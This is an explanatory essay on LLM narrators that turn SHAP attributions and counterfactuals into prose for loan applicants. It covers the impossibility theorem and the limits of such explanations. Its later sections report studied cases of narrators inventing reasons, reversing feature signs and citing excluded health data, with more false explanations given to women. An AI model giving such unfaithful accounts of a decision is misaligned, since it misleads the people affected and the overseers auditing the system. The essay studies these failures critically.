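# Follow-up questions that an AI explanation cannot answer

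## What an explanation contains and what people ask next

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the decisions of machine learning models understandable to people. Much of it concerns models that take facts about a person and return a score, such as the chance that an applicant will fail to repay a loan. These models usually combine their inputs in ways too complicated for anyone to find the reason for a score by inspecting the model. Researchers have therefore written separate programs that analyze a single decision, for instance by computing how much each input contributed to it, and output a table or chart. Developers increasingly pass that output to a large language model, which rewrites it as prose and takes questions about it.

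Such a system has three programs. The predictive model makes decisions. The explanation method probes that model and outputs numbers about one of its decisions. The narrator is a language model that turns those numbers into sentences and answers the user's follow-up questions. In the simplest systems, the narrator has no access to the predictive model.

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) give two reasons for adding a narrator. The first is that loan applicants cannot be expected to know what a contribution of +0.135 means. The second is that Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of decisions that rest on high-risk systems, which include those used for credit scoring.

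### From the decision to the reply

Suppose an applicant asks why the lender refused her. The predictive model has already scored her application. The explanation method now computes the contribution of each input, and the software writes the result into a prompt. In the experiments of Van den Bulck and colleagues, the prompt also describes the data, explains what the numbers mean, and lists the applicant's details beside the averages for accepted applicants. It also includes her score, the threshold, and instructions on content and style. The narrator writes its reply from this material. One narrative in their paper explains a refusal mainly by the length of the loan, which was 48 months against an average of around 18 among approved applicants.

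If the applicant types a second question, the software adds it to the conversation and the narrator writes another answer from the same material. The predictive model does not run again unless a developer has connected the narrator to it.

We should expect people to ask follow-up questions. Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, argue that people come to an explanation with different aims and knowledge, so one fixed explanation cannot serve them all. They showed 120 people explanations of image classifiers and let half of them question what looked like an automated system but was a human expert. The conversation improved comprehension and trust, while reading further material alone did not. The result shows that good answers to follow-up questions are valuable, but not that a language model with only one table to work from can supply them, since the experts could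 draw on everything they knew about the methods.

### Three kinds of explanation

In an invented example, a lender uses a predictive model to give every loan applicant an approval score between 0 and 1, and approves those who score at least 0.50. The average score is 0.60. One applicant scores 0.32, so the lender refuses her. Her debt ratio, the share of her income that goes to repaying debts, is 45%.

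A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input, giving how much that input contributed to one prediction compared with a baseline. ("Feature" is the usual word for an input.) Hers looks like this:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Average score (the baseline) | 0.60 |
| Debt ratio | −0.20 |
| Income | −0.12 |
| Years in the job | +0.04 |
| Her score | 0.32 |

The most widely used attributions are SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee (2017) adapted them in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* from a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. The calculation starts from the score one would expect knowing nothing about the applicant, here 0.60. It then adds her features one at a time and records how much the expected score changes. The size of each change can depend on the order, because a high debt ratio may matter more alongside a low income, so the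 method averages over all possible orders. Three features can come in six orders. If adding the debt ratio lowers the expected score by 0.14 in the two orders where it comes first, 0.20 in the two where it comes second and 0.26 in the two where it comes last, its SHAP value is −0.20.

The values always add up to the prediction. If f(x) is the score, φ₀ the baseline and φ₁ to φₘ the contributions of the m features, then

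f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. The exact calculation takes a lot of computation, so they also proposed approximations. Some of these assume that the features are independent, but income and debt ratio hardly are.

A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a person who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have received it with £45,000. Their definition holds every other variable constant, and the ideal counterfactual alters the values as little as possible. One refusal can have many counterfactuals, and Wachter et al. often prefer a varied set to the single smallest change, because the person may be unable to make that change. In the invented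 case, the lender gives the applicant only one counterfactual, which is that she would be approved if she cut her debt ratio from 45% to 30%.

The third kind of explanation is an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which shows how a model's prediction for one person changes as a single feature varies. To draw one, a program copies the person's record, moves that feature through a range of values while leaving everything else unchanged, and runs the model at each step. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues introduced these curves in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) because the older practice of plotting only the average over all cases can mislead. In one of their simulations, the average line was nearly flat even though the input strongly affected the predictions, which rose with it in some cases and fell in others. The lender has not drawn an ICE curve for the applicant's income,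 which would show her score at each level of income with her debt ratio still at 45%.

### Which method answers which question

The applicant now has the attribution and the counterfactual, and she asks three more questions. Why does my debt ratio count against me? What if I earned 10,000 more? Is the model fair to women?

Researchers often sort such questions with the XAI Question Bank from *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020). Liao and colleagues listed the existing explanation methods, worked out which questions each could answer, and added questions about the system as a whole. The bank has nine types of question. "Input", "Output" and "Performance" questions are about the training data, what the system produces and how well it works. "How" questions are about the model's overall logic. "Why" and "Why not" questions are about a single prediction, and "What if" questions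 are about what the prediction would be after a given change. "How to be that" questions are about what change would lead to a different prediction, and "How to still be this" questions are about what changes would leave the prediction the same.

The three researchers then interviewed 20 design and user-experience staff at IBM about what the users of their products want to know. They collected 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine types. Some of the other 46 were about why the system uses a certain feature, and Liao and colleagues call these follow-up questions. One designer complained about LIME, an attribution method related to SHAP. She said it could give a garment's boot cut as the reason it would not sell, but left her wondering whether a skinny cut would have made a difference.

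The applicant is in much the same position. The table below matches the question types to the three kinds of explanation. It draws on the mapping by Liao and colleagues, a shorter version in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026), and *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), which names ICE curves under "What if". For the question types in the last row, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) mostly points to written documentation and standard accuracy figures.

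| Question type | Example from the loan case | Feature attribution | Counterfactual | ICE curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | Why did I score 0.32? | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Why not | Why was I not approved? | No | Yes | No |
| What if | What if I earned 10,000 more? | No | Only for the change it names | Yes, for the feature plotted |
| How to be that | What would get me approved? | No | Yes | Yes, if the curve reaches 0.50 |
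| How to still be this | How much could my income change without altering the decision? | No | No | Yes, for the feature plotted |
| How | How does the model score people in general? | No | No | No |
| Input, Output, Performance | How often is the model wrong? | No | No | No |

Both mappings list counterfactuals as an answer to Why. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, divide Why into narrower questions and disagree. In their view, a counterfactual does not show which features mattered most to the original score, or whether a feature's present value raised or lowered it. Their reading seems safer. Cutting the debt ratio to 30% would get the applicant a loan, but that alone does not make the debt ratio the main cause of her score of 0.32.

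Xuan and colleagues call a question out of scope when its answer cannot be derived from the explanation on display. In their study, a credit card customer has a score of 31 and would like 50. The questions are which features had the biggest impact, whether a feature's current value helped or hurt, what would happen if that value rose, and what the customer could change to reach 50. None of the three kinds of explanation can answer all four, and a question that is out of scope for one can be within scope for another.

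The question about earning 10,000 more is the clearest example. An ICE curve for income would answer it, but the attribution and the counterfactual do not, so it is out of scope for this applicant.

Her question about the debt ratio is why the model treats a high ratio as a bad sign, which is a follow-up question in the sense of Liao and colleagues. The table above shows that the ratio counted against her by 0.20, but no column explains why.

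Her explanation is even less able to show whether the model is fair to women, because that depends on how the model treats many applicants and the explanation covers only one decision. The closest question in the Question Bank is about the limitations and biases of the data. In *Explaining the Road Not Taken*, Shen and Huang (2021) compared 43 Question Bank questions with the forms of explanation in 218 papers on language processing, and listed this question among ten that the existing forms cannot address well. Their survey stops in 2020 and does not cover loan data in tables, so the finding is only suggestive for her case.

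The Question Bank also has gaps, because its makers questioned designers and not the people who use the decisions or are subject to them. Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, watched 12 art historians use an image search tool and had to add 11 questions, including who is responsible for the system. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, let 24 people without technical training ask questions about two systems, one that predicts employment and one that monitors the health of older people. Participants who saw high risks asked about the intentions behind the system, while those who saw low risks asked more about how it works. A refused applicant may well see high risks too and ask about the lender's intentions, which no attribution contains.

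### Inventing an answer and misreading a number

A narrator can make two kinds of error, which need different remedies. The first is misreading a number. If the narrator writes that the applicant's years in the job lowered her score, but the table shows +0.04 in that row, anyone with the table can catch the mistake. The second is inventing an answer, also called confabulation, which means answering an out-of-scope question as if the explanation supported the reply. For example, the narrator might write that the model penalises her debt ratio because it has learned that heavily indebted people miss payments. This may be true, but no row in the table confirms or contradicts it. It would not be a confabulation if the narrator openly offered the same thought as general knowledge about lending.

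Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, build this division into their method of scoring narratives. They check the order of the features' importance, the sign of each contribution and the quoted values against the SHAP table. They call any other reason given in a narrative an assumption, such as the remark that a team's many fouls hurt its chances of an award because people dislike aggressive play in football. Their prompt asks the narrator for such suggestions. Because they have nothing to check these assumptions against, they try measuring how improbable each sentence is according to a language model. "Exercise is unhealthy" scores as almost three times as improbable as "Exercise is healthy". This measure may help to catch absurd claims about the world, but it doesn't show what a particular predictive model has learned.

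Misreadings, by contrast, are easy to count. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested five language models on four datasets. All five stated at least 90% of feature values correctly on every dataset, but they made more errors about signs, the direction of each feature's effect. On a set of German loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right direction for 98% of the features and GPT-4o mini for only 60.5%. In 86% of sign errors, the model presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the adverse decision. Having no checking account, for instance, sounds bad but counted in the applicant's favour. The researchers call such statements plausible falsehoods. The small, cheap models made most of them, and the newest models would probably make fewer.

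Some errors are borderline. Even when all of a student's main features pointed towards passing, two of the five models generated explanations that included a negative factor, such as telling students with no failed classes that they had "faced challenges in the past". Van den Bulck and colleagues describe this as inventing a reason. It belongs with the misreadings because the student's record in the prompt contradicts the sentence, so a checker can find the error.

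Strictly, a statement about the predictive model is faithful if it is true of that model. Both research groups instead measure agreement with the SHAP table, so even a perfect score doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues say openly that they assume the table is correct. Kim and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail for complex models, and that a fluent narrator then makes a wrong result sound authoritative.

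### Four ways to respond

Suppose the applicant asks what would happen if she earned 10,000 more, and the narrator has only the attribution and the counterfactual in its prompt. It can answer from general knowledge, for example by saying that lenders tend to favor higher incomes. It can abstain, declining to answer because it lacks the evidence. It can disclose the scope of the explanation, telling her that neither the attribution nor the counterfactual supports a conclusion about a higher income, and why. Or, if a developer has given it the means, it can make a tool call. *TalkToModel* (2022) does this by turning such a question into an operation that changes the feature and gets a new prediction from the predictive model.

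## Why the answer cannot be worked out from the explanation

A narrator without tools has only the attribution and the counterfactual, and it cannot work out the effect of a higher income from them. Very different models can produce the same attribution, and the right answer differs from one model to the next. This is true even though the attribution includes a number for income, which the explanation method got by running the predictive model on many altered versions of the application.

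### Two models with the same attribution

Imagine a predictive model with a single feature, which takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often. The applicant has the value 1. Here are two such models:

| Feature value | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 (the applicant) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With only one feature, the SHAP value is the score minus the average score. That is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 in both models, so both explanations consist of a baseline of 0.5, a contribution of −0.1 and a score of 0.4. But if the applicant raises the feature to 2, her score becomes 0.8 in model A and 0.3 in model B. A lender with a threshold of 0.50 would approve her under A and refuse her under B.

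The minus sign means only that the score at her value is below the average over all values. It does not show whether higher or lower values score better. If the feature were called "income", a narrator would probably guess higher, and might well be right. But that guess would come from general knowledge about lending, because the explanation is the same either way.

The problem remains when a model has more features. If the model adds up a separate contribution for each feature, the calculation above applies to every one of them. If the features interact, each SHAP value is an average over more predictions, so more combinations of predictions can produce the same average.

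### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity.

Completeness is the property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy: the contributions always add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

Linearity concerns models that add up separate functions of the features, so that f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₘ(xₘ). A method is linear if, for such a model, each feature gets the contribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Together, the two properties fix the contribution of feature j in these models:

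φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]

Here xⱼ is the applicant's value, Xⱼ is a value drawn at random from the baseline data, and E is the average. The formula is the subtraction that gave −0.1 above. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a baseline case to the case in question.

Now suppose that someone has to decide, from the attribution alone, whether the score rises or falls as a feature increases from the applicant's present value. She may use any rule she likes, including one that involves chance. The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it answers "rises" when the score does rise. Its specificity is the probability that it answers "falls" when the score falls. Bilodeau and colleagues take both probabilities at their lowest over all the models in question, and they prove that for every rule

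specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Answering by coin toss gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5. Always answering "rises" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Both totals are 1, and according to the theorem no rule can get a higher total. This is what Bilodeau and colleagues mean when they say that attributions need not improve on random guessing.

Models A and B have identical attributions, so any rule based only on the attributions must answer "rises" with the same probability p for both. The rule is then right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p, and these add up to 1 whatever p is.

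The last step of the proof is to show that such a pair of models always exists. For any behavior of the score near the applicant's value and any target number for the attribution, the researchers construct a model that has both. The model follows the given behavior within a window around her value, and they attach a straight line outside the window on one side. The contribution is the score at her value minus the average, so they can tilt the line to shift the average until the contribution equals the target number, without changing anything inside the window. Doing this once for a rising score and once for a falling one, with the same target number, produces the pair.

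The construction assumes that the baseline data include something outside the window (one training example is enough) and that the predictive model comes from a family flexible enough to contain such bent lines, such as neural networks. The proof covers the version of SHAP that most software computes, which fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the alternative version but leave it to future work.

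*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for decision trees, which arrive at a score through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the debt ratio exceeds 40%. The paper calls an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of scores for other cases that the applicant's score alone would allow. SHAP values are uninformative for trees of unlimited depth. They depend only on the average score and on the scores of cases that share at least one feature value with the applicant. A deep tree can isolate any case that shares none in a tiny branch of its own and give it any score. Adding explanations for any finite number of other applicants does not help.

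Günther and colleagues add that no way of presenting an explanation can restore information that it lacks. A more capable language model used as a narrator may read the table more accurately, but the table will still lack the same information.

### How often the sign misleads

The theorem describes the worst case, which might not matter much if misleading models were rare. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also look at averages, starting with a family of very simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is fixed and at least 2. They draw the coefficient a from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and explain the prediction at x = 1. In the baseline data, xⁿ averages between 0.5 and 1, and the calculation assumes that x averages zero.

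For n = 2, a = 1 and an average x² of 0.6, the model's output at x = 1 is 0 and its average output is 0.6, so the attribution is −0.6. But the model's slope at x = 1 is 2 − 1 = 1, so a small increase in the feature raises the output. The sign is wrong in this way whenever a lies between 1/n and 1/(1 − m), where m is the average of xⁿ. That range always includes 0.5 to 2, which covers about 29% of the normal distribution, so anyone who trusts the sign will be wrong about more than a quarter of the models in this family. This figure depends on the family and is not an estimate for loan models.

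The researchers also tested neural networks on real data. They used five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets, and trained ten networks on each. For 20 test cases per dataset, they made copies in which only one feature changed, by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on the copies. From the outputs, they determined whether increasing the feature raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. They then tried to predict both from the attributions, using 40 different cutoffs.

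SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, some simpler methods, including LIME and the plain gradient (the slope of the model at the case itself), did much better on certain tasks but failed on others. Bilodeau and colleagues see no way to know in advance whether a method will work on a given task without strong additional knowledge. On images, no method clearly beat guessing.

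The experiments used small networks and ordinary benchmark datasets, so they do not show how often SHAP values would mislead a particular lender's customers. They do suggest that the theorem matters for models people would actually build. It also makes sense that the gradient did well, because it measures how the model's output responds when an input changes, but only for tiny changes, much smaller than an extra 10,000 in income.

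### What escapes the theorem

If the predictive model is linear, the applicant can work out the answer from the attribution. In a linear model, a SHAP value is the feature's weight times the difference between the person's value and the average. Suppose the applicant earns 30,000 and the average is 42,000. Her contribution of −0.12 then comes from a gap of 12,000, so each extra 1,000 of income adds 0.01 to her score. Earning 10,000 more would raise her score from 0.32 to 0.42, and she would still be refused.

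This calculation requires knowing the average income and that the model is linear, but her explanation includes neither fact. If the lender's software put both into the prompt, a narrator could do the calculation. Without them, no one can conclude anything about a raise from the −0.12.

Other facts about the model would help less. A lender can constrain a model so that a higher income never lowers the score. The narrator could then rule out a fall, but only because of the constraint, not the attribution, and it could not say how large any rise would be. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP values become informative for trees if the recipient knows a limit on the depth, and they suggest supplying such information with the explanation. But they regard informativeness as a minimum requirement. An explanation can rule out some patterns of predictions without answering the applicant's question.

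The theorem also does not limit someone who can run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, given a cap on how steeply a model's output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether it responds to any of ten features. The test would detect a response of more than 1% to a 5% change in the features over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The applicant has named the change she is asking about, so a single run with her new income would give the score. This is why some systems give the narrator tools that query the model.

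### What a counterfactual leaves open

The applicant's other explanation is that the lender would approve her if her debt ratio fell from 45% to 30%. Unlike the attribution, this counterfactual is a definite fact about what the model does with a different input. Counterfactuals would even distinguish model A from model B, since the value given would be 2 for A and 0 for B. But each one covers only one combination of inputs.

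The applicant might wonder whether 35% would be enough, or whether 25% would be safe. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that a model's score need not keep moving in the same direction as an input changes. A model might favor people who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have spent five or more. Someone who stops short of the recommended value, or overshoots it, could therefore be worse off.

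The answer can be worked out, however, if the explanation method guarantees that it has found the nearest point with a different decision. Every nearer point must then lead to a refusal, so 35% would not be enough. Günther and colleagues prove that counterfactuals with this guarantee are informative even for very complex models, but they say practical methods rely on search shortcuts that cannot provide it.

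"Nearest" also depends on how the method compares different features. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data make 5,000 dollars of income equivalent to a year in the job, and another whose data make 10,000 dollars equivalent to a year. The applicant has been given neither the guarantee nor the scale her lender's method uses. With both, she might get an answer about her raise. If 10,000 dollars more in income counted as a smaller change than 15 points of debt ratio, she could conclude that the raise alone would not win approval.

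Counterfactuals also hold everything else constant, but changing one thing in a person's life can change others. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a person increases his income by changing jobs, which resets his years of employment, and he still does not get the loan. If he had waited for a raise, his years in the job would have grown too, and a smaller increase in income would have been enough.

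The same difficulty is sharper for our applicant because her debt ratio is a share of her income. With an income of 30,000, a ratio of 45% means she repays 13,500 a year. If she earned 40,000 and her repayments stayed the same, the ratio would fall to about 34%. An ICE curve for income, or a new run that changes only her income, would keep the ratio at 45% and so describe someone whose repayments had risen to 18,000. Before anyone can answer her "what if", they have to settle whether she means her repayments or her debt ratio to stay the same.

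One refusal can also have many counterfactuals, each describing a different route to approval. Huang and Grote (2026) call this the Rashomon problem in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. Which counterfactual is useful depends on the person's aim. Someone who wants to do better next time needs to know what she can change, while challenging the decision requires knowing whether it depended on something that should not count, such as race. People cannot change most such features, so Huang and Grote doubt that a single counterfactual can serve both purposes. They propose letting people test a limited number of their own.

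In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal and Tan (2020) used SHAP and LIME to rank the features of 200 test cases from each of three income or credit datasets. A program then searched for counterfactuals by changing only one of the top three features. On a set of German credit applications, this often succeeded in fewer than 30% of attempts. When the program could instead change every feature except the top three, it succeeded almost every time. The comparison is uneven because the program could change only one feature in the first test but 17 in the second. Still, it shows that a person can often reverse a decision without changing any of the features that an attribution ranks highest.

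A counterfactual also does not rank the features, and Barocas and colleagues warn that an applicant may never learn which one hurt their application most. Mothilal and Tan ranked features by how often they changed across a varied set of counterfactuals. On the German data, the correlation between these scores and those of SHAP or LIME was below 0.25. The methods largely agreed on a dataset where one feature, the loan grade, dominated the predictions.

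Even with both the weights and a counterfactual, an applicant cannot work out the answers to some follow-up questions. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) describes a refusal in which income and loan amount have the largest weights. The weights alone do not show whether changing either income or loan amount would be enough to reverse the decision, whether both would have to change, or whether even that would fail. Our applicant's counterfactual settles this for one change to her debt ratio, but not for a change to her income or a smaller change to both.

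### Three meanings of "why did this feature matter?"

Her other question was why her debt ratio counts against her. She may be asking how the model uses the ratio in its calculation, what in the training data led the model to penalize it, or whether heavy debt causes people to miss payments. The same sentence can express all three, and a narrator can easily shift from one to another.

If she means the computation, the answer is inside the model. In a small decision tree, one could find the questions that involve the debt ratio and follow the branches from them. For a neural network, researchers measure how internal parts such as neurons or layers contribute to the model's behavior. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this component attribution.

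A SHAP value doesn't show whether the model treats the applicant's debt ratio as worse because her income is low. The −0.20 for her debt ratio is an average of drops that vary with the order in which the calculation adds her features. A model in which the debt ratio always lowers the expected score by 0.20 would produce the same entry in the table.

Depending on the version of SHAP, the table may not even show whether the model uses the feature. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares interventional SHAP values, which break the link between features when filling in unknown ones, with observational SHAP values, which preserve it. In the observational version, a feature that the model ignores can receive a large value because it is correlated with one the model uses. The paper recommends the interventional version for loan applicants, who want to know about the model, but finds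 the observational version better at recovering the true features in a biological example.

If she means the training data, the evidence has to come from the records of past borrowers. Those with debt ratios above 40% may have defaulted more often, or the model may have learned the pattern from a few hundred unusual loans. Data attribution methods estimate how individual training examples shaped a model's behavior. In principle, one could remove a group of loans, retrain the model and see whether the penalty for a high debt ratio shrinks.

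The SHAP calculation begins after training is over. It may use past borrowers' incomes and debt ratios as a baseline, but it does not use their repayment records. One also cannot infer the data from the attribution. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports 93,510 comparisons between models that make equivalent predictions. Attributions agreed perfectly when models of the same type learned from the same data, but they often differed substantially between types, such as a linear model and a tree. An attribution therefore reflects the developer's choice of model as well as any pattern in the data.

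The third meaning is about the world. High debt ratios and missed payments may go together because debt strains a household's budget, or because illness or job loss leads to both. In the second case, paying off the debt would do less to prevent a default than the model's score suggests. A model can predict defaults without distinguishing between these cases. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) explains that ordinary machine learning uses associations whatever their origin.

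Attributions can therefore be badly misleading about causes. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows that this happens even with two features. One reason is collider bias, which arises when two things affect a third and we compare only cases where the third is the same. Suppose low income and heavy spending both raise a person's debt ratio. Among people with the same ratio, those with low incomes tend to spend less. If people who spend less repay more reliably, a model that uses the ratio may predict better repayment for people with lower incomes, even though losing income doesn't help anyone repay a loan. Martin and Haufe correct for such effects by including knowledge of the causal structure in the calculation, and some associations then disappear or reverse.

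That knowledge has to come from outside the attribution. It could come from an experiment, or from data on outcomes combined with a defensible account of what affects what. According to the 2020 paper on pitfalls, the average of everyone's ICE curves can be read as a causal effect if the model predicts well and the other features account for whatever influences both the debt ratio and repayment, without introducing new bias. *FADO* (2026) trains a neural network on artificial datasets whose causes are known, so that the network can estimate from a new dataset how intervening on each feature would change the outcome on average. The network works from a table of many cases and their outcomes, whereas the narrator has only one applicant's contributions.

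Running the predictive model again would not answer this third question either. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that changing an input and watching the decision reveals a cause, but only of the system's behavior. If the score rises when the debt ratio falls, the applicant has learned how the lender will treat her, but not whether a lower debt ratio would make her more likely to repay.

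## Answering from general knowledge

The applicant's table shows that her debt ratio lowered her score by 0.20, but not why. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about credit and could explain that heavily indebted people have less to fall back on when their income drops. The simplest way to handle her question is to let the narrator include that reason.

### The case for adding reasons

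People who ask why a feature mattered usually want a cause, or at least some context, and a list of contributions gives them neither. Even the cardiovascular clinicians in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, who mostly liked SHAP charts, recommended adding the normal ranges of the measurements. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports that clinicians accepted a decision-support system more when it included a clinical explanation than when it showed results alone or results with SHAP values. Higher acceptance is only good if the system's advice is sound, but the finding suggests that the clinical explanation offered something the numbers lacked.

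If the narrator offered no reason, the applicant would probably guess at one herself. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) points out that analysts and users already turn SHAP values into stories by hand, and that these stories involve assumptions too. When the researchers asked members of the public to explain an image classifier's mistakes, about a fifth of the answers left out the one part of the image known to have caused the mistake, while the language model's stories always included it. A narrator can also draw on more knowledge of lending than most applicants have, so its guess may well be better than hers.

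### SHAPstories and CFstories

Martens and colleagues used GPT-4 to write two kinds of story. For a SHAPstory, they describe the dataset and its features in the prompt, explain what SHAP values are, and give the prediction and whether it was correct. They then ask for a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have made this prediction. The story should use the features with the largest SHAP values, take no more than eight sentences and end with a summary. A table of the person's details and SHAP values follows, but it cannot provide the plausible-sounding reasons that they ask for.

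A CFstory explains why an image classifier made a mistake. A program divides the image into labeled segments, such as "cloud" or "person", blurs each one and runs the classifier again. If the class changes, the blurred segment is the counterfactual. GPT-4 receives the old and new class, the segment's name and a description of the image. In one case, a classifier labeled a lighthouse as a missile until the program blurred a cloud. GPT-4 suggested that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch. The program had shown that the cloud affected the classification, but GPT-4 added the comparison to a trail itself.

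The researchers ran four surveys:

| Survey | People | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| CFstories, general public | 82 | At least as convincing as the person's own story in 75.4% of cases |
| SHAPstories, general public | 66 | Convincing in 93.2% of cases |
| SHAPstories, data scientists | 36 | Convincing in 77.8% of cases |
| SHAPstories against SHAP plots, general public | 68 | 83.8% picked the right summary of a credit decision with a story, 33.8% with a plot |

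Only 38.9% of the data scientists felt the stories made them more confident in their own understanding, but 83.3% would use them to explain predictions to a general audience.

The fourth survey also asked how changing two features would likely affect the model's decision. With a story, 64.7% of respondents answered correctly, compared with 48.5% with a plot. SHAP values alone cannot answer this question, so a correct answer depends partly on a good guess about credit, and the stories may have helped people guess. The difference on a third question was not significant. When respondents made the credit decision themselves, 44.1% agreed with the model in both formats.

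These results favor stories over plots, but they do not show that the added reasons helped. A SHAPstory also leaves out minor features and puts the rest into prose, and prose alone may account for much of the preference. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested explanations on members of the public and medical students, who seemed to prefer one method to SHAP. When the researchers controlled for format, they found that most of this was a preference for text. None of the four surveys compared a text with added reasons to one without them, which would directly test whether the reasons helped.

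The survey on image classifiers is more concerning. GPT-4 also wrote stories without being told which segment had changed the classification. People still found these at least as convincing as their own in 66.8% of cases, only about nine percentage points less than when GPT-4 was given the counterfactual. The stories were evidently convincing mostly for reasons other than evidence about the classifier.

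Five data scientists objected to the assumptions in the SHAPstories, and one described them as "postulating beyond the facts". For example, a story about a refused loan ends with the claim that the decision seems to underscore the model's emphasis on "financial stability and income sources". This interpretation of the model doesn't correspond to any row in the table. The story also wrongly describes the applicant as living in "their own house", when the table lists the housing as rented.

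### Scoring the added reasons

To check narratives automatically, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had a second language model extract each feature's rank, sign and value, along with any assumption about why it mattered. They then compared the rank, sign and value with the SHAP table. When they shuffled the SHAP values before generating 60 narratives, this check caught all 60, and it wrongly flagged only one of 53 correct narratives written by people.

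The researchers' measure of how improbable an assumption sounds is called perplexity. If a language model gives the n words of a sentence the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each based on the words before it, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If every word had a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. Rarer wording raises the perplexity, and the researchers hoped that less reasonable claims would raise it too.

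In an easy test, the researchers rewrote 47 assumptions by hand to sound unreasonable, and perplexity rose for all but five. They then gave the narrators false SHAP tables, with the signs and the order of importance reversed, so a narrator might have to explain why scoring five goals had hurt a team's chances of an award. This should have made the assumptions stranger, but perplexity did not rise consistently, and for two of the four narrators it fell. The researchers suspect that language models make even nonsensical claims sound as natural as they can.

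With the false tables, the narrators also often gave the original, sensible sign instead of the reversed one. Depending on the narrator, this happened for 15% to 31% of features, compared with about 4% expected from ordinary errors. On the credit data, GPT-4o got every sign right when the tables were genuine, but gave the original sign for 36% of features whose signs had been reversed. A narrator can therefore look perfectly accurate until the predictive model does something unexpected.

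Real models also do unexpected things, such as counting the lack of a checking account in a loan applicant's favor. In the tests by Van den Bulck and colleagues, the two smallest narrators presented 51% to 59% of favorable features as reasons for the adverse decision, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a Saudi dataset on employees, one to five years of work experience always counted in a person's favor. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 narratives, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". Women received more of these false explanations because they were twice as likely as men to have one to five years of experience.

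Better checking can remove most such errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a system in which one program compares each narrative with the SHAP table and returns the errors to the narrator for correction. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds cut the number of unfaithful narratives by 90%. But the program checks only ranks, signs and values. The paper drops perplexity as a test of plausibility, and its optional second check looks for awkward transitions and faulty logic. A narrative can therefore be rated "100% faithful to the SHAP table" even if every reason it gives for the numbers is false.

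### Why a plausible reason can be false of the model

A reason can be true in general without having influenced a model's prediction. Van den Bulck and colleagues trained a model to predict which students would fail, without giving it health data, and told the language models narrating its predictions that health was excluded. GPT-4o mini still mentioned health in 27.9% of its narratives about students in poor health, compared with 1.8% of those about other students. In nearly half of the mentions, it claimed that health affected the outcome. One student read that very bad health "can significantly affect your ability to focus and perform well in school". This is sensible, but it cannot explain the prediction, because the model had no information about the student's health.

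One of the SHAPstories by Martens and colleagues contains almost the same sentence, about a student whose poor health "could be affecting their ability to focus on academics". Their model did have health as an input, so here the reason might be correct. Readers cannot tell from the wording which model each sentence fits, and a measure of plausibility would give both sentences similar scores.

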